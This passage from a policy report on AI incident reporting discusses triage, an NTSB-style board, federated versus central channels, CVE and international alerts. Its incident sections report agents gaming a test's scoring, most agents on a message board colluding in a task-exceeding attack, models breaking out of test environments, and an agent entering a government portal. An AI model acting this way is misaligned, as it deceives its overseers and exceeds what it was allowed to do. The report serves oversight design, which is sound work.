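The order in which an office handles reports may also change who sends them. Cebrian and colleagues added this effect to their model. A group's incentive to report falls the next month if the office handles a smaller share of its reports than the group expected, and rises if the share is larger. The incentive *I* becomes *I* × (1 + γ(π − β)), where π is the share handled, β is the share expected and γ sets how quickly people react.

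Suppose users expect the office to handle half of their reports but it handles only 30 percent, and γ is 0.2. Their incentive to report falls by 4 percent a month. If the number of reports falls in proportion, the office would go from receiving 25 reports a month to about 15 after a year.

In the researchers' simulation, experts' incentive to report rose while that of ordinary users and crowdsourced testers fell. Security and alignment problems became rarer because the office kept dealing with them. Problems with content moderation and user experience came back. An official who saw only that complaints were falling could wrongly conclude that these problems were going away.

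The researchers wrote this feedback into the model, so the simulation can't show that real people behave this way. It may even be too optimistic, because the incentive in the model never falls below half its normal level, while a parent who gets no reply to two complaints may stop complaining altogether.

Cebrian and colleagues then applied their method to 152,296 conversations with toxic content from WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. They estimated damage and the work needed from software ratings of each conversation's toxicity, and estimated accessibility from its number of turns. When the simulated office put high scores first, it dealt with the most damaging conversations early and left easier ones for later.

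This check confirms that the sorting method works on a large set of real conversations, but it tests little else. Nobody had filed these conversations as reports, so the check could not show whether people stop reporting when an office ignores them. The ranking score also includes damage, so the most damaging conversations will rank near the top almost by definition. In a better test, an actual reporting office could reply promptly to a randomly chosen half of the people who reported something and compare how many in each half reported again.

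Until somebody runs that test, a sensible policy is to spend most review time on the highest-scoring reports and a fixed share, perhaps a tenth, on reports chosen at random from the rest. The random sample would also show officials whether serious problems were getting low scores.

### How an accident board works

Officials can deal with many reports by writing to a company or asking for a repair, but a serious incident may need a full investigation. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress set up in 1967 to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads and water. It has carried out more than 130,000 investigations and made almost 13,500 safety recommendations, according to Global Aerospace's *From Where I Sit*.

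The board is separate from the Department of Transportation because it often has to examine the department's own part in an accident, as an archived NTSB leaflet explains. For example, after a fatal collision over the Potomac, the board blamed the department's Federal Aviation Administration for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. According to National Academies slides on the board, the members serve fixed, staggered terms, which makes it harder for one president to replace them all at once.

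After a major crash, the NTSB sends a "Go Team" of specialists in areas such as engines, weather and air traffic control. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes how investigators collect flight logs and maintenance records and interview people. Companies cannot simply refuse, because the board can issue subpoenas, question people under oath and inspect wreckage and test records, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. If the crash turns out to be a crime, the FBI or local police take the lead.

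The board also needs people who know the aircraft, many of whom work for the company that built it. The board therefore names the manufacturer, the airline and others as "parties" to the investigation. NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the rules. Parties supply technical experts, who report to the board, but cannot send lawyers. Parties also check the factual reports and can propose causes and recommendations, which the board publishes. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. The board members then discuss that report in a public meeting.

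The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot regulate or punish anyone, and it states that its analysis and finding of probable cause cannot be used as evidence in court. Lawyers can still use the underlying facts. This rule is better for victims than the immunity in Moran's reporting bill, which would keep a developer's whole report out of court.

An AI board could use the same arrangement. After the Hugging Face attack, engineers from OpenAI and Hugging Face could have served as parties and compared their logs under the board's supervision. OpenAI would have checked the facts without editing the conclusions. CSET has proposed an independent agency of this kind to find root causes and recommend safety measures based on them. Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) asked Congress to open an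 investigation and consider independent oversight.

An AI board would probably depend on the companies it investigated even more than the NTSB does in aviation, because few people outside those companies have trained a frontier model. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended that the NTSB strengthen its party process and manage its staff and other resources better. An AI board should start with enough of its own specialists to challenge what a developer's engineers tell it.

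### Six days at OpenAI

The closest thing to an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack took place on OpenAI's terms. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examined how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes those terms in unusual detail.

| | NTSB crash investigation | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
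|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The board, using its legal authority | OpenAI |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site; the original plan was two |
| Scope | The probable cause, including any failings of the regulator | Seven agreed questions, for dates that OpenAI set |
| Evidence | Whatever the board can obtain, if necessary by subpoena | About 1,300 transcripts, message-board data and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers; no access to the main model involved |
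| Company's influence on the report | Checks facts and proposes findings | Could redact any non-public information and suggest other changes |
| Repairs | The board recommends them and follows up | Outside the scope |

The agreed questions included which models took part and whether they tried to hide their actions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The researchers could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

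Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow. Some also objected to calling the review independent, since OpenAI could redact the report and choose not to invite the same people again. The researchers wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they had noted it. That answers part of the objection, but a reviewer who depends on a company's invitation may still be cautious about offending it.

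Wijk and colleagues defended the exercise as "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had given outsiders access before its own investigation had finished. It invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The outsiders published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. They corrected a common account of it: they found that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how to fool the test's scoring system, not to steal the answers.

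The review was therefore useful as an early account of the facts, but it could not establish the root cause. METR had itself recommended a much more extensive investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the planned repair would address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. They might also remove parts of that data and retrain a model to see whether its behaviour changed. METR expected such an investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

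Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of break-ins by Anthropic's models. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. But Anthropic must agree to any extension, and redactions can limit what readers learn even when the investigator is well informed. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from a separate assessment of AI research could support several interpretations.

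A voluntary review also depends on the company wanting one. GovAI's proposal to make independent investigations compulsory for serious incidents would remove that dependence, provided the investigators had the right to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. They might still have to withhold details that would help attackers, but someone other than the company should decide which details to withhold.

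### Letting AI agents file and sort reports

The team at OpenAI could not have read all the evidence in six days. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, and the message board held about 1.2 million relevant entries. The researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Sol had also supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. It also made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. They found no case of deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have detected one. Even so, they thought the work couldn't have been done in the time available without AI.

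Developers have the same problem when they search their own records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts to find four incidents. One was from January, and Anthropic had missed it until August. At one minute per transcript, a person working full time would need more than 4,000 years to read them all. People therefore can't do all of this sorting, but they need a way to check the AI system that does it.

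Officials can test whether an AI system misses serious reports by hiding known cases among the real ones. If they added 50 realistic serious reports and the system flagged 45, they would know that it had missed a tenth of them. Officials should also read a random sample of the reports that the system rejected. If they read 200 and found nothing serious, as many as 1.5 percent of the others might still be serious, or 1,500 out of 100,000. Using a model from a different developer than the one under investigation would also help, though different models may miss some of the same things.

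Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, would also let agents file reports themselves. They propose tools for collecting and submitting information, filters for worthless reports, and methods for analysing and answering the rest on a large scale. The case for this is strongest for agents that people run on their own computers, because no developer or cloud company can watch them. If a small firm's agent started sending forged invoices, a customer's agent could notice the pattern and report it, with a copy of the messages, before anybody at either firm had looked.

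That report might be hard to follow up if the forging agent is anonymous, because the customer's agent may know only an email address. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents identifiers and, in some cases, linking the agents to a person or company accountable for them. The link can be private as long as an authority can look it up when necessary.

Agents could also send huge numbers of convincing but false reports, and an attacker could use this to distract officials from a real incident. Chan and colleagues ask whether reporting systems should require proof that a real person is involved. That would keep out some spam, but also useful reports from agents acting on their own. Officials could instead put reports from agents in a separate queue, require logs as evidence, and limit how many reports each registered company's agents can submit.

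It is also unclear whether agents would report one another. During the Hugging Face attack, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in, although they recognised that this was unethical and outside their task. An agent that works for a potential victim may be a better source than one in the offender's group. Nobody has tested how often agents report real incidents or invent false ones, so for now their reports should supplement those from people and ordinary monitoring software.

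### Answers, repairs and warnings

People who report a danger should be told what happened next, so that they are less likely to give up on reporting. Officials might tell a parent who reported the pharmacy chatbot that they had confirmed the error, that the pharmacy had corrected it on a certain date, and whom to contact if it came back. If each message took five minutes, replying to all 42 monthly reports in the simulation would take three and a half hours. When officials have to keep part of an investigation secret, they can still say that they have received the report and whether they are acting on it.

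Someone also has to check the repair. A week after OpenAI cleared its agents' message board, the agents had rebuilt it. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic paused some security tests after its own incidents, then resumed them before its full investigation was complete. By then it had added a system to detect a model trying to escape from a test or reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the changes publicly, so other developers can learn from them, but the description does not prove that they work. An outside tester could recreate the original conditions and try to repeat the failure.

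The NTSB's recommendations are a useful model for follow-up. The board can't make anyone adopt them, but the Department of Transportation must answer each one addressed to it in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The board publishes its recommendations and records whether the response is acceptable. It can also apply public pressure. In February 2026 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, criticised a House aviation bill that followed a collision in which 67 people died (AM 590 The Answer, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'*). An AI board could likewise publish which developers had made a recommended repair. In an emergency, though, public criticism would be too slow, and a regulator would need the power to order the repair.

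The lesson then has to reach other developers. This partly happened in 2026, when the Hugging Face news led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other laboratories to do the same. Anthropic's later improvements also drew on evidence that OpenAI had shared. But nobody had to follow Anthropic's advice or say whether they had.

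When a regulator sends out a warning, it could routinely ask each developer to reply within 30 days with the number of records it searched, the method it used and anything it found. Finding nothing in 200 transcripts would mean much less than finding nothing in 200 million, so the regulator could ask a developer that had searched only 200 to search again.

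## One central body or many connected ones

From January 2027, a frontier developer could have to report the same incident to authorities in California, New York and Illinois. The White House is also planning its own early-warning system for AI companies. One way to avoid duplicate reporting is to send every report to a single body.

Whether incident reports should go to one central body or many connected ones is a separate question from whether a few organisations or many should build and control AI, though people often confuse the two. The answers can differ. Many companies and volunteers write software, but security teams look up its flaws in one catalogue. Conversely, several American states want separate reports from the handful of companies that train frontier models.

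### Counting links and steps

If 20 organisations want to warn one another directly about dangerous AI systems, they need 190 links (20 × 19 / 2), each with its own contact person and confidentiality agreement. If they all report to one hub instead, they need 20. Fifty organisations would need 1,225 direct links, or 50 links to a hub.

A middle course is to set up four smaller hubs with five members each and connect every hub to the other three. That takes 26 links, 20 to members and six between hubs, compared with 20 for a single hub. If one hub closes, five organisations lose their connection instead of all 20.

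Links are only useful if warnings get through. If a warning must pass five steps and each works 80 percent of the time, it has a 33 percent chance of getting through (0.8⁵). A second, independent route raises this to 55 percent. But two routes often lead to the same engineers. A parent might report the pharmacy chatbot's unit error to the pharmacy while a charity reports it to a regulator, and the same team at the developer would still have to investigate and repair it. If the routes share those last two steps, the chance is 49 percent.

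Adding more routes can't raise the chance that a warning gets through above 64 percent (0.8²), because every warning has to pass the same two shared steps, each of which succeeds 80 percent of the time. With two routes, raising those steps to 95 percent each would lift the chance to 69 percent. The percentages are invented, but they suggest that new reporting forms will achieve little unless the people who receive the reports can handle them.

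### Three ways to organise the channels

| | Single hub | Separate sector or state bodies | Federated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nobody has to search for the right office, but everything joins one queue | Quick within a field, slow when a warning concerns another | Quick within a field, and beyond it if forwarding is automatic |
| Coverage | Wide on paper, though one form may suit some groups badly | Each body knows its own field, but some incidents belong to nobody | Wide, if one body accepts what the others refuse |
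| Expertise | Strong on AI, weaker on medicine or banking | The reverse | Both, if the bodies share AI specialists |
| Duplicated work | Least | Most | Some |
| Secrecy | Few people see a report, but one theft could expose them all | One theft exposes only some reports | Each forwarded copy could leak |
| Capture by industry | Companies need to win over only one office | Harder, though companies may seek out the mildest office | Another body can contradict a captured one |
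| Failure | Every channel stops | One field loses its channel | Others can take over, if they have practised |

A hub that can pass reports on quickly does not need experts in every field. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which gives people one place to report many kinds of emergency. The center sends reports of environmental damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. A similar service would also suit a company attacked by an unknown AI agent.

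Aviation regulators instead set up at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, dispatchers and flight attendants. A form for pilots can include questions about altitude and instructions that would make little sense to a mechanic. Parents and testers who report AI problems would similarly need separate forms.

Keeping details of unrepaired flaws secret is a serious problem for a central hub. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had copied any data, but the system was an attractive target because it held so many plants' weaknesses in one place. A central AI office could reduce this risk by asking for the dangerous details only when somebody needs them.

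Who runs a hub also matters. Wei and Heim warn that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad. But choosing an agency that can't punish anyone isn't enough to get companies to take part. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined NASA's confidential reporting system for rail by 2022.

### The CVE catalogue and its funding scare

The best-known shared catalogue of technical flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which began in 1999. It gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, a small component that thousands of products use to record their activity. If five suppliers send a security team warnings about this flaw, the team can tell from the number that all five warnings are about the same one.

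CVE is less centralised than it looks. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the common catalogue under a contract with the US government, but several hundred organisations, many of them software makers, can assign numbers to flaws and write the entries. Other databases then add details, such as how severe a flaw is.

In April 2025 that contract came within hours of lapsing, and MITRE warned that the programme might be interrupted. On 16 April MITRE announced that the government had found "incremental funding" (Krebs on Security, *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). Some of the programme's board members had already spent a year planning to move the programme to a new CVE Foundation. They wanted to remove a "single point of failure", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*.

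The catalogue kept running, so nobody knows how much damage a closure would have done. Hundreds of organisations could assign numbers, but the common service still depended on the one contract that paid for it. A federated system for AI incidents could have the same weakness if every organisation in it relied on one server or one budget.

CISA argues that the government should keep control because private organisations "face conflicts of interest" and may put shareholders ahead of national security. This is a fair concern about a catalogue paid for by the companies whose flaws it lists. But CISA is defending its own role, and the 2025 scare happened under government sponsorship.

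*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that members of Congress planned to write that role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that detailed rules could make the programme less adaptable, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. A law could guarantee funding and a backup operator but leave the format of entries to specialists.

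The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes instead that a shared catalogue only assign numbers to software flaws and keep the basic records, while national or regional programmes build their own services on top. Several governments, philanthropies and industry would fund the catalogue. The institute warns that without reform the system could fragment, and defenders would have to work out which flaw an alert referred to.

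### A hub that cannot keep up

A central service can also fail while its funding continues. NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to try to analyse every CVE entry and add details such as severity scores. In April 2026 it announced that it would do this only for entries meeting certain criteria. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST scientist Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

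CVE submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that NIST analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, a record. But *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that 96,000 new entries are forecast for 2026, partly because AI helps people find flaws faster. If NIST matched its 2025 total, it would analyse about 44 percent of them.

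Anyone who relied on NIST's severity scores now has to get them elsewhere for many entries. A central AI office could have the same problem, especially if AI agents start filing reports. It could guard against this by letting sector bodies do the detailed analysis while it keeps the common list.

CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE entries. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to judge whether quality was improving. An AI reporting office should publish such figures from the start, including how long reports wait and how many lack basic information.

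### Overlapping rules for cyber incidents

American rules on reporting cyberattacks are the result of each authority designing its own channel. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) lists most of the rules in this table.

| Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian federal agencies | CISA | 1 hour |
| Banks | Their federal regulator | 36 hours |
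| Credit unions | National Credit Union Administration | 72 hours |
| Operators of critical infrastructure, under a 2022 law | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| Publicly traded companies | Investors, through the Securities and Exchange Commission | Four business days after deciding that the incident matters to investors |

A large bank can fall under three of these rules at once, and the deadlines start at different times. During the first two days of an attack, its security staff may have to help lawyers fill in forms instead of getting the attacker out. In 2023 a federal council led by the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 reporting requirements run by 22 agencies. It recommended a common definition, a standard form, and a study of whether companies could use a single portal.

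The 2022 law includes two useful remedies. A federal agency that receives a report must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. A company also doesn't have to report to CISA separately if it has already given another agency much the same information within a similar timeframe, and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. The bank can then keep dealing with the regulator that knows it, while the agencies forward the reports.

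Implementation has been slow. CISA published a draft of the detailed rules in April 2024, then missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final version. AI authorities have an easier task because they have far fewer existing rules to reconcile, but each new law will make that task harder.

### State AI laws beside federal plans

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so they already share one part of a federated system, but they have no common deadline or recipient. A developer that used one form for all three states would have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, and could send California the same notice 12 days early.

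The FRONTIER Act would create a federal duty to report to the Commerce Department and replace parts of the state laws. The strongest argument for this is that the dangers cross state borders. A federal office could compare incidents across the country, see classified intelligence about who was behind an attack, and order a developer in any state to act. Congress could also fund one team of AI specialists more easily than 50 states could compete for them.

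The states can reply that they passed laws while Congress was still debating bills. Differences between state laws can also show which rules work. Wei and Heim cite research on state data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. If Congress had imposed one national rule with the same loophole, researchers could not have made this comparison.

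Federal and state rules can also work together. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer could then comply by following the federal rule, and California could still penalise it for breaking that rule. But California would not automatically receive a copy of the report. A federal law should require that the state get one, because state officials may have to respond to a local emergency before federal officials have read the report.

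Abolishing the state channels before a federal office is working would be risky. Until January 2025, a presidential order required developers of the most powerful models to report certain test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, which immediately removed that channel's legal basis. A later president or Congress could do the same to another federal channel, but state offices would still receive some reports.

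### CSET's federated hybrid

Dixon and Frase of CSET want one authority to write the rules and several organisations to apply them. They call this "federated", meaning a central framework of minimum requirements that agencies and private organisations can adapt. Others use the word for separate bodies that agree on formats and pass reports to one another. CSET's version would make reports easier to compare, but it wouldn't by itself ensure that anyone forwarded them.

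Its hybrid combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and all three would apply to the pharmacy chatbot. The company would have to report the child's illness to a regulator. The pharmacist who corrected another family's dose could choose to report a near miss, and the sick child's parents could report what happened themselves. All three reports would include the same basic facts about the system and the harm, and a health regulator could also ask for the child's age and weight.

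CSET's main evidence for common rules comes from health care. American states adopted a national list of serious medical incidents in different ways, which made it hard to combine their figures and spot national trends. Dixon and Frase found the same problem on a smaller scale in AI, where the two main public incident databases had developed separate classifications of harm, so researchers could not easily compare them.

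They also argue that a mandate brings in reports that would otherwise stay hidden. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. It then ordered manufacturers to report such crashes, and recorded 522 in less than two years. The increase is weaker evidence than it appears, because the first figure counts investigations and the second counts reports, and because more cars had such systems by then.

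CSET is probably right that an authority has to set the minimum rules, since companies and governments have not formed the network that McGregor hoped would grow around the AI Incident Database. McGregor also warns that security specialists and general safety specialists have different priorities and methods, and that forcing one group's habits on the other slows both down. The minimum report should therefore be short enough for both a hospital and a security team to fill in easily.

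The members of CSET's proposed investigation agency would need protection from political dismissal. The US Cyber Safety Review Board had members from government and industry. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed them in January 2025, while they were investigating a major Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies.

### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

Another proposal from 2024, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, would centralise the reports themselves. These reports would cover dangerous abilities found in a model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human control. Reporting would therefore start earlier than it does for incidents, often before anyone outside the developer had used the model.

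The process has three roles. A "finder", who may work for the developer or outside it, reports the ability to a government coordinator. The coordinator judges how urgent the report is and sends it to "defenders", who can act on it. CISA would lead the response to a hacking ability, and a health agency might lead the response to a biological danger.

In the proposal's hypothetical example, a developer finds halfway through training that its model can break into the computers that run power and water systems. The coordinator tells CISA, which checks the result. The developer tightens security around the model, then works with government agencies to find and repair the weaknesses the model can exploit. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but most of its attacks fail.

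Anthropic did something like this without a coordinator in April 2026. It released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic chose most of these organisations itself. A government coordinator might have known of a vulnerable water company that had no contact with Anthropic.

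The coordinator would have about 15 staff, cost roughly $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. The cost per report would be about $80,000 with 100 reports and $8,000 with 1,000. Each employee would handle between about 7 and 67 reports a year. Handling 67 could be difficult if many needed testing, though the defenders would do much of the testing.

The proposal favours one place to report and several specialised agencies to respond, with other channels left open. CSET favours central rules but decentralised collection of reports. The two approaches could be combined, with hospitals and the public reporting incidents through CSET's channels and a small secure office handling reports of dangerous capabilities. The main difficulty would be deciding which capabilities count as dangerous, since many of the experts thought existing definitions were too vague.

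### When a few organisations control the AI

If only a few companies can run the most capable models, a government can stop a model very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and disabled both models for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

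The warning had come from inside the industry, after researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and sells access to its models, used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that the method it had reviewed revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported.

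The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day. The government did not publish its evidence, so it is hard to judge whether the shutdown was justified. But the case does show that a government able to recall a model within hours could also do so by mistake. Officials should have to give the developer specific reasons immediately and let an independent body review them within days.

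Outsiders could test Fable 5 because it was on public sale, but they could not test a secret model inside a company or a single state project. Until such a model harmed someone outside, insiders would be almost the only people who could spot its risks, and they might share the same assumptions or fear prosecution for revealing secrets.

In 1983, engineers at the Soviet nuclear power station at Ignalina found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. The designers knew about this fault, but they did not fix it promptly at other stations or make sure that operators understood the danger, and no independent regulator or newspaper could force them to act. The same effect contributed to the Chernobyl explosion three years later.

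Civil society would have few incidents to collect under such a system. It would be most useful in getting independent inspectors inside, defending employees who report dangers, and pressing legislators and courts to examine secret decisions. It could also watch for capture. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that government control over releases could leave only a few models approved.

Supporters of concentrated control can reply that outside evaluators, as well as employees, could report risks from inside a developer. A government could require every developer to host evaluators and let them report directly to a regulator. This is a good reply if the evaluators can publish or report their findings without needing permission from the people running the project. In a state project, that would require at least one body, such as a court or legislative committee, that does not answer to those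 people.

### When anyone can run the model

Once developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run it. Hospitals, small firms and hobbyists will use it in ways that no developer anticipated, and many of them can see when something goes wrong. This is why Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain.

Nobody can recall an open model after its release. Suppose 10,000 organisations run an open model with a dangerous flaw, and 90 percent install a corrected version within a month. Even that impressive response would leave 1,000 organisations running the flawed version. Criminals would keep it on purpose. Similarly, the maintainers of Log4j quickly released a fix for its flaw, but the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer.

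The response then has to reach the people running the model. A download site can remove the dangerous version and put a warning on the page. Cloud companies can search for copies on their machines, and banks can block suspicious payments. Each needs a slightly different message, so a federated system suits this work better than one regulator with a list of frontier developers.

Civil society groups would identify a much larger share of the risks. Consumer groups could combine complaints from different companies, and independent researchers could test whether a flaw occurred in several versions of a model. Universities or nonprofits could run a help desk for people who don't know what software harmed them. These groups need steady funding, because volunteers may not be available when a serious warning arrives on a holiday.

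Supporters of open models can also argue that more people can respond. Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the July attack after commercial models had refused to help. A hospital can repair or switch off its own copy of a model without waiting for the company that made it. This argument is strong for mistakes and ordinary software flaws, but much weaker for an ability that helps someone make a biological weapon, because one person who refuses to update the model could do great harm.

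### What would decide between them

Governments could test the channels before relying on them. They could write 100 realistic warnings, send half to a central hub and half to a set of connected bodies, and measure how many reached the right person and how long it took. Some warnings should fall between fields, such as one about a medical chatbot that also leaks bank details. They could then switch off the central server for a day and see whether the connected bodies could carry on without it.

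Supporters of a hub expect fewer lost warnings and less duplicated work, while supporters of separate bodies expect the extra routes to bring in information that the hub would miss. Officials could check this by recording whether each duplicate report added anything new and how long it took to process. Separate channels would be hard to justify if only 1 in 100 duplicates added something, but 15 in 100 would be worth a few hours of extra reading.

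The existing cases can't settle who should control AI. Almost all the known break-ins of 2026 involved models from a few large developers, and similar incidents with open models may have gone unnoticed. Researchers would need to record who first noticed each problem with either kind of model, how long it took to tell someone able to act, and how much harm continued afterwards. They should look at severe misuse separately, because a system that quickly repairs thousands of small faults might still fail to stop one catastrophic attack.

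## Passing warnings between countries

The Future Society points out that a model from one country can run on computers in a second and do harm in a third. Authorities in the third country usually have no right to the reports that the developer files at home. California's SB 53 does not list foreign governments among those that may receive the state's reports, so Australia depended on OpenAI to reveal that an agent had entered its Medicare portal. The EU is a partial exception, because its reporting duty also covers foreign companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there.

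Suppose an American developer made the pharmacy chatbot with the unit error, and a Canadian chain also uses it. The same error could happen there, since Canadians often give their weight in pounds. Even if the American pharmacy told a US regulator about the sick child, nobody would have to tell the regulator's Canadian counterpart, which might treat the first Canadian case as an isolated mistake.

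Most of the 36 experts at The Future Society's meeting in December 2025 wanted countries to harmonise their definitions, reporting standards and enforcement. Otherwise, they argued, companies can choose the most lenient jurisdiction and some incidents will be nobody's responsibility. Others replied that countries differ too much in how much risk they accept and what their agencies can do. The Future Society recommends a compromise in which national systems can exchange reports without identical rules.

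### The OECD's common form

The OECD has already designed a form for such exchanges, described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). Perset and her colleagues began with 88 possible criteria from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four systems and added 19 others. Anyone can fill in the form, including users, victims and developers' staff. Its severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", so people can also report near misses.

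Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and version, and the company behind it are all optional. This makes sense for victims, who may not have all of this information. Hugging Face could have filed a valid report in mid-July, even though it could not have named the developer. But a foreign regulator that received such a report might not be able to tell whether the same model was in use in its own country. The framework lets authorities make more criteria mandatory, and they should do so for developers, who have this information.

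The framework sets a data format but doesn't require anyone to report or share anything. Perset and colleagues "encouraged" national authorities to test it and planned to use it in the OECD's incident monitor, which would start accepting reports from the public as well as searching the news. The European Commission said in September 2025 that its draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems was meant to align with the framework. That December, The Future Society was still asking international institutions to explain how to put the framework into practice.

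Shared definitions help once countries decide to share reports. Suppose 12 countries each receive two reports of the same dosing error. Two reports may look like bad luck, but 24 with the same codes would stand out quickly. If only three countries share, there are only six reports to compare, however good the form is. A common form makes sharing easier, but a government can still withhold a report because it would embarrass an important company or because national law makes it confidential.

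### What governments have announced

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Five days later, the White House announced that the two countries had "established" a dialogue on AI and had "agreed to establish" a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The dialogue is a series of talks, so it cannot replace a channel that someone can use at any hour.

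The channel still seemed to be a plan in November. Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

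A channel also needs someone who will answer. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis. At present they talk mostly between their top leaders. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes Bessent on the four meetings Trump and Xi planned for 2026. A channel that depends on two leaders may not outlast them, so the channel should have permanent staff and regular tests. During the Cold War, operators in Washington and Moscow sent each other a test message every hour.

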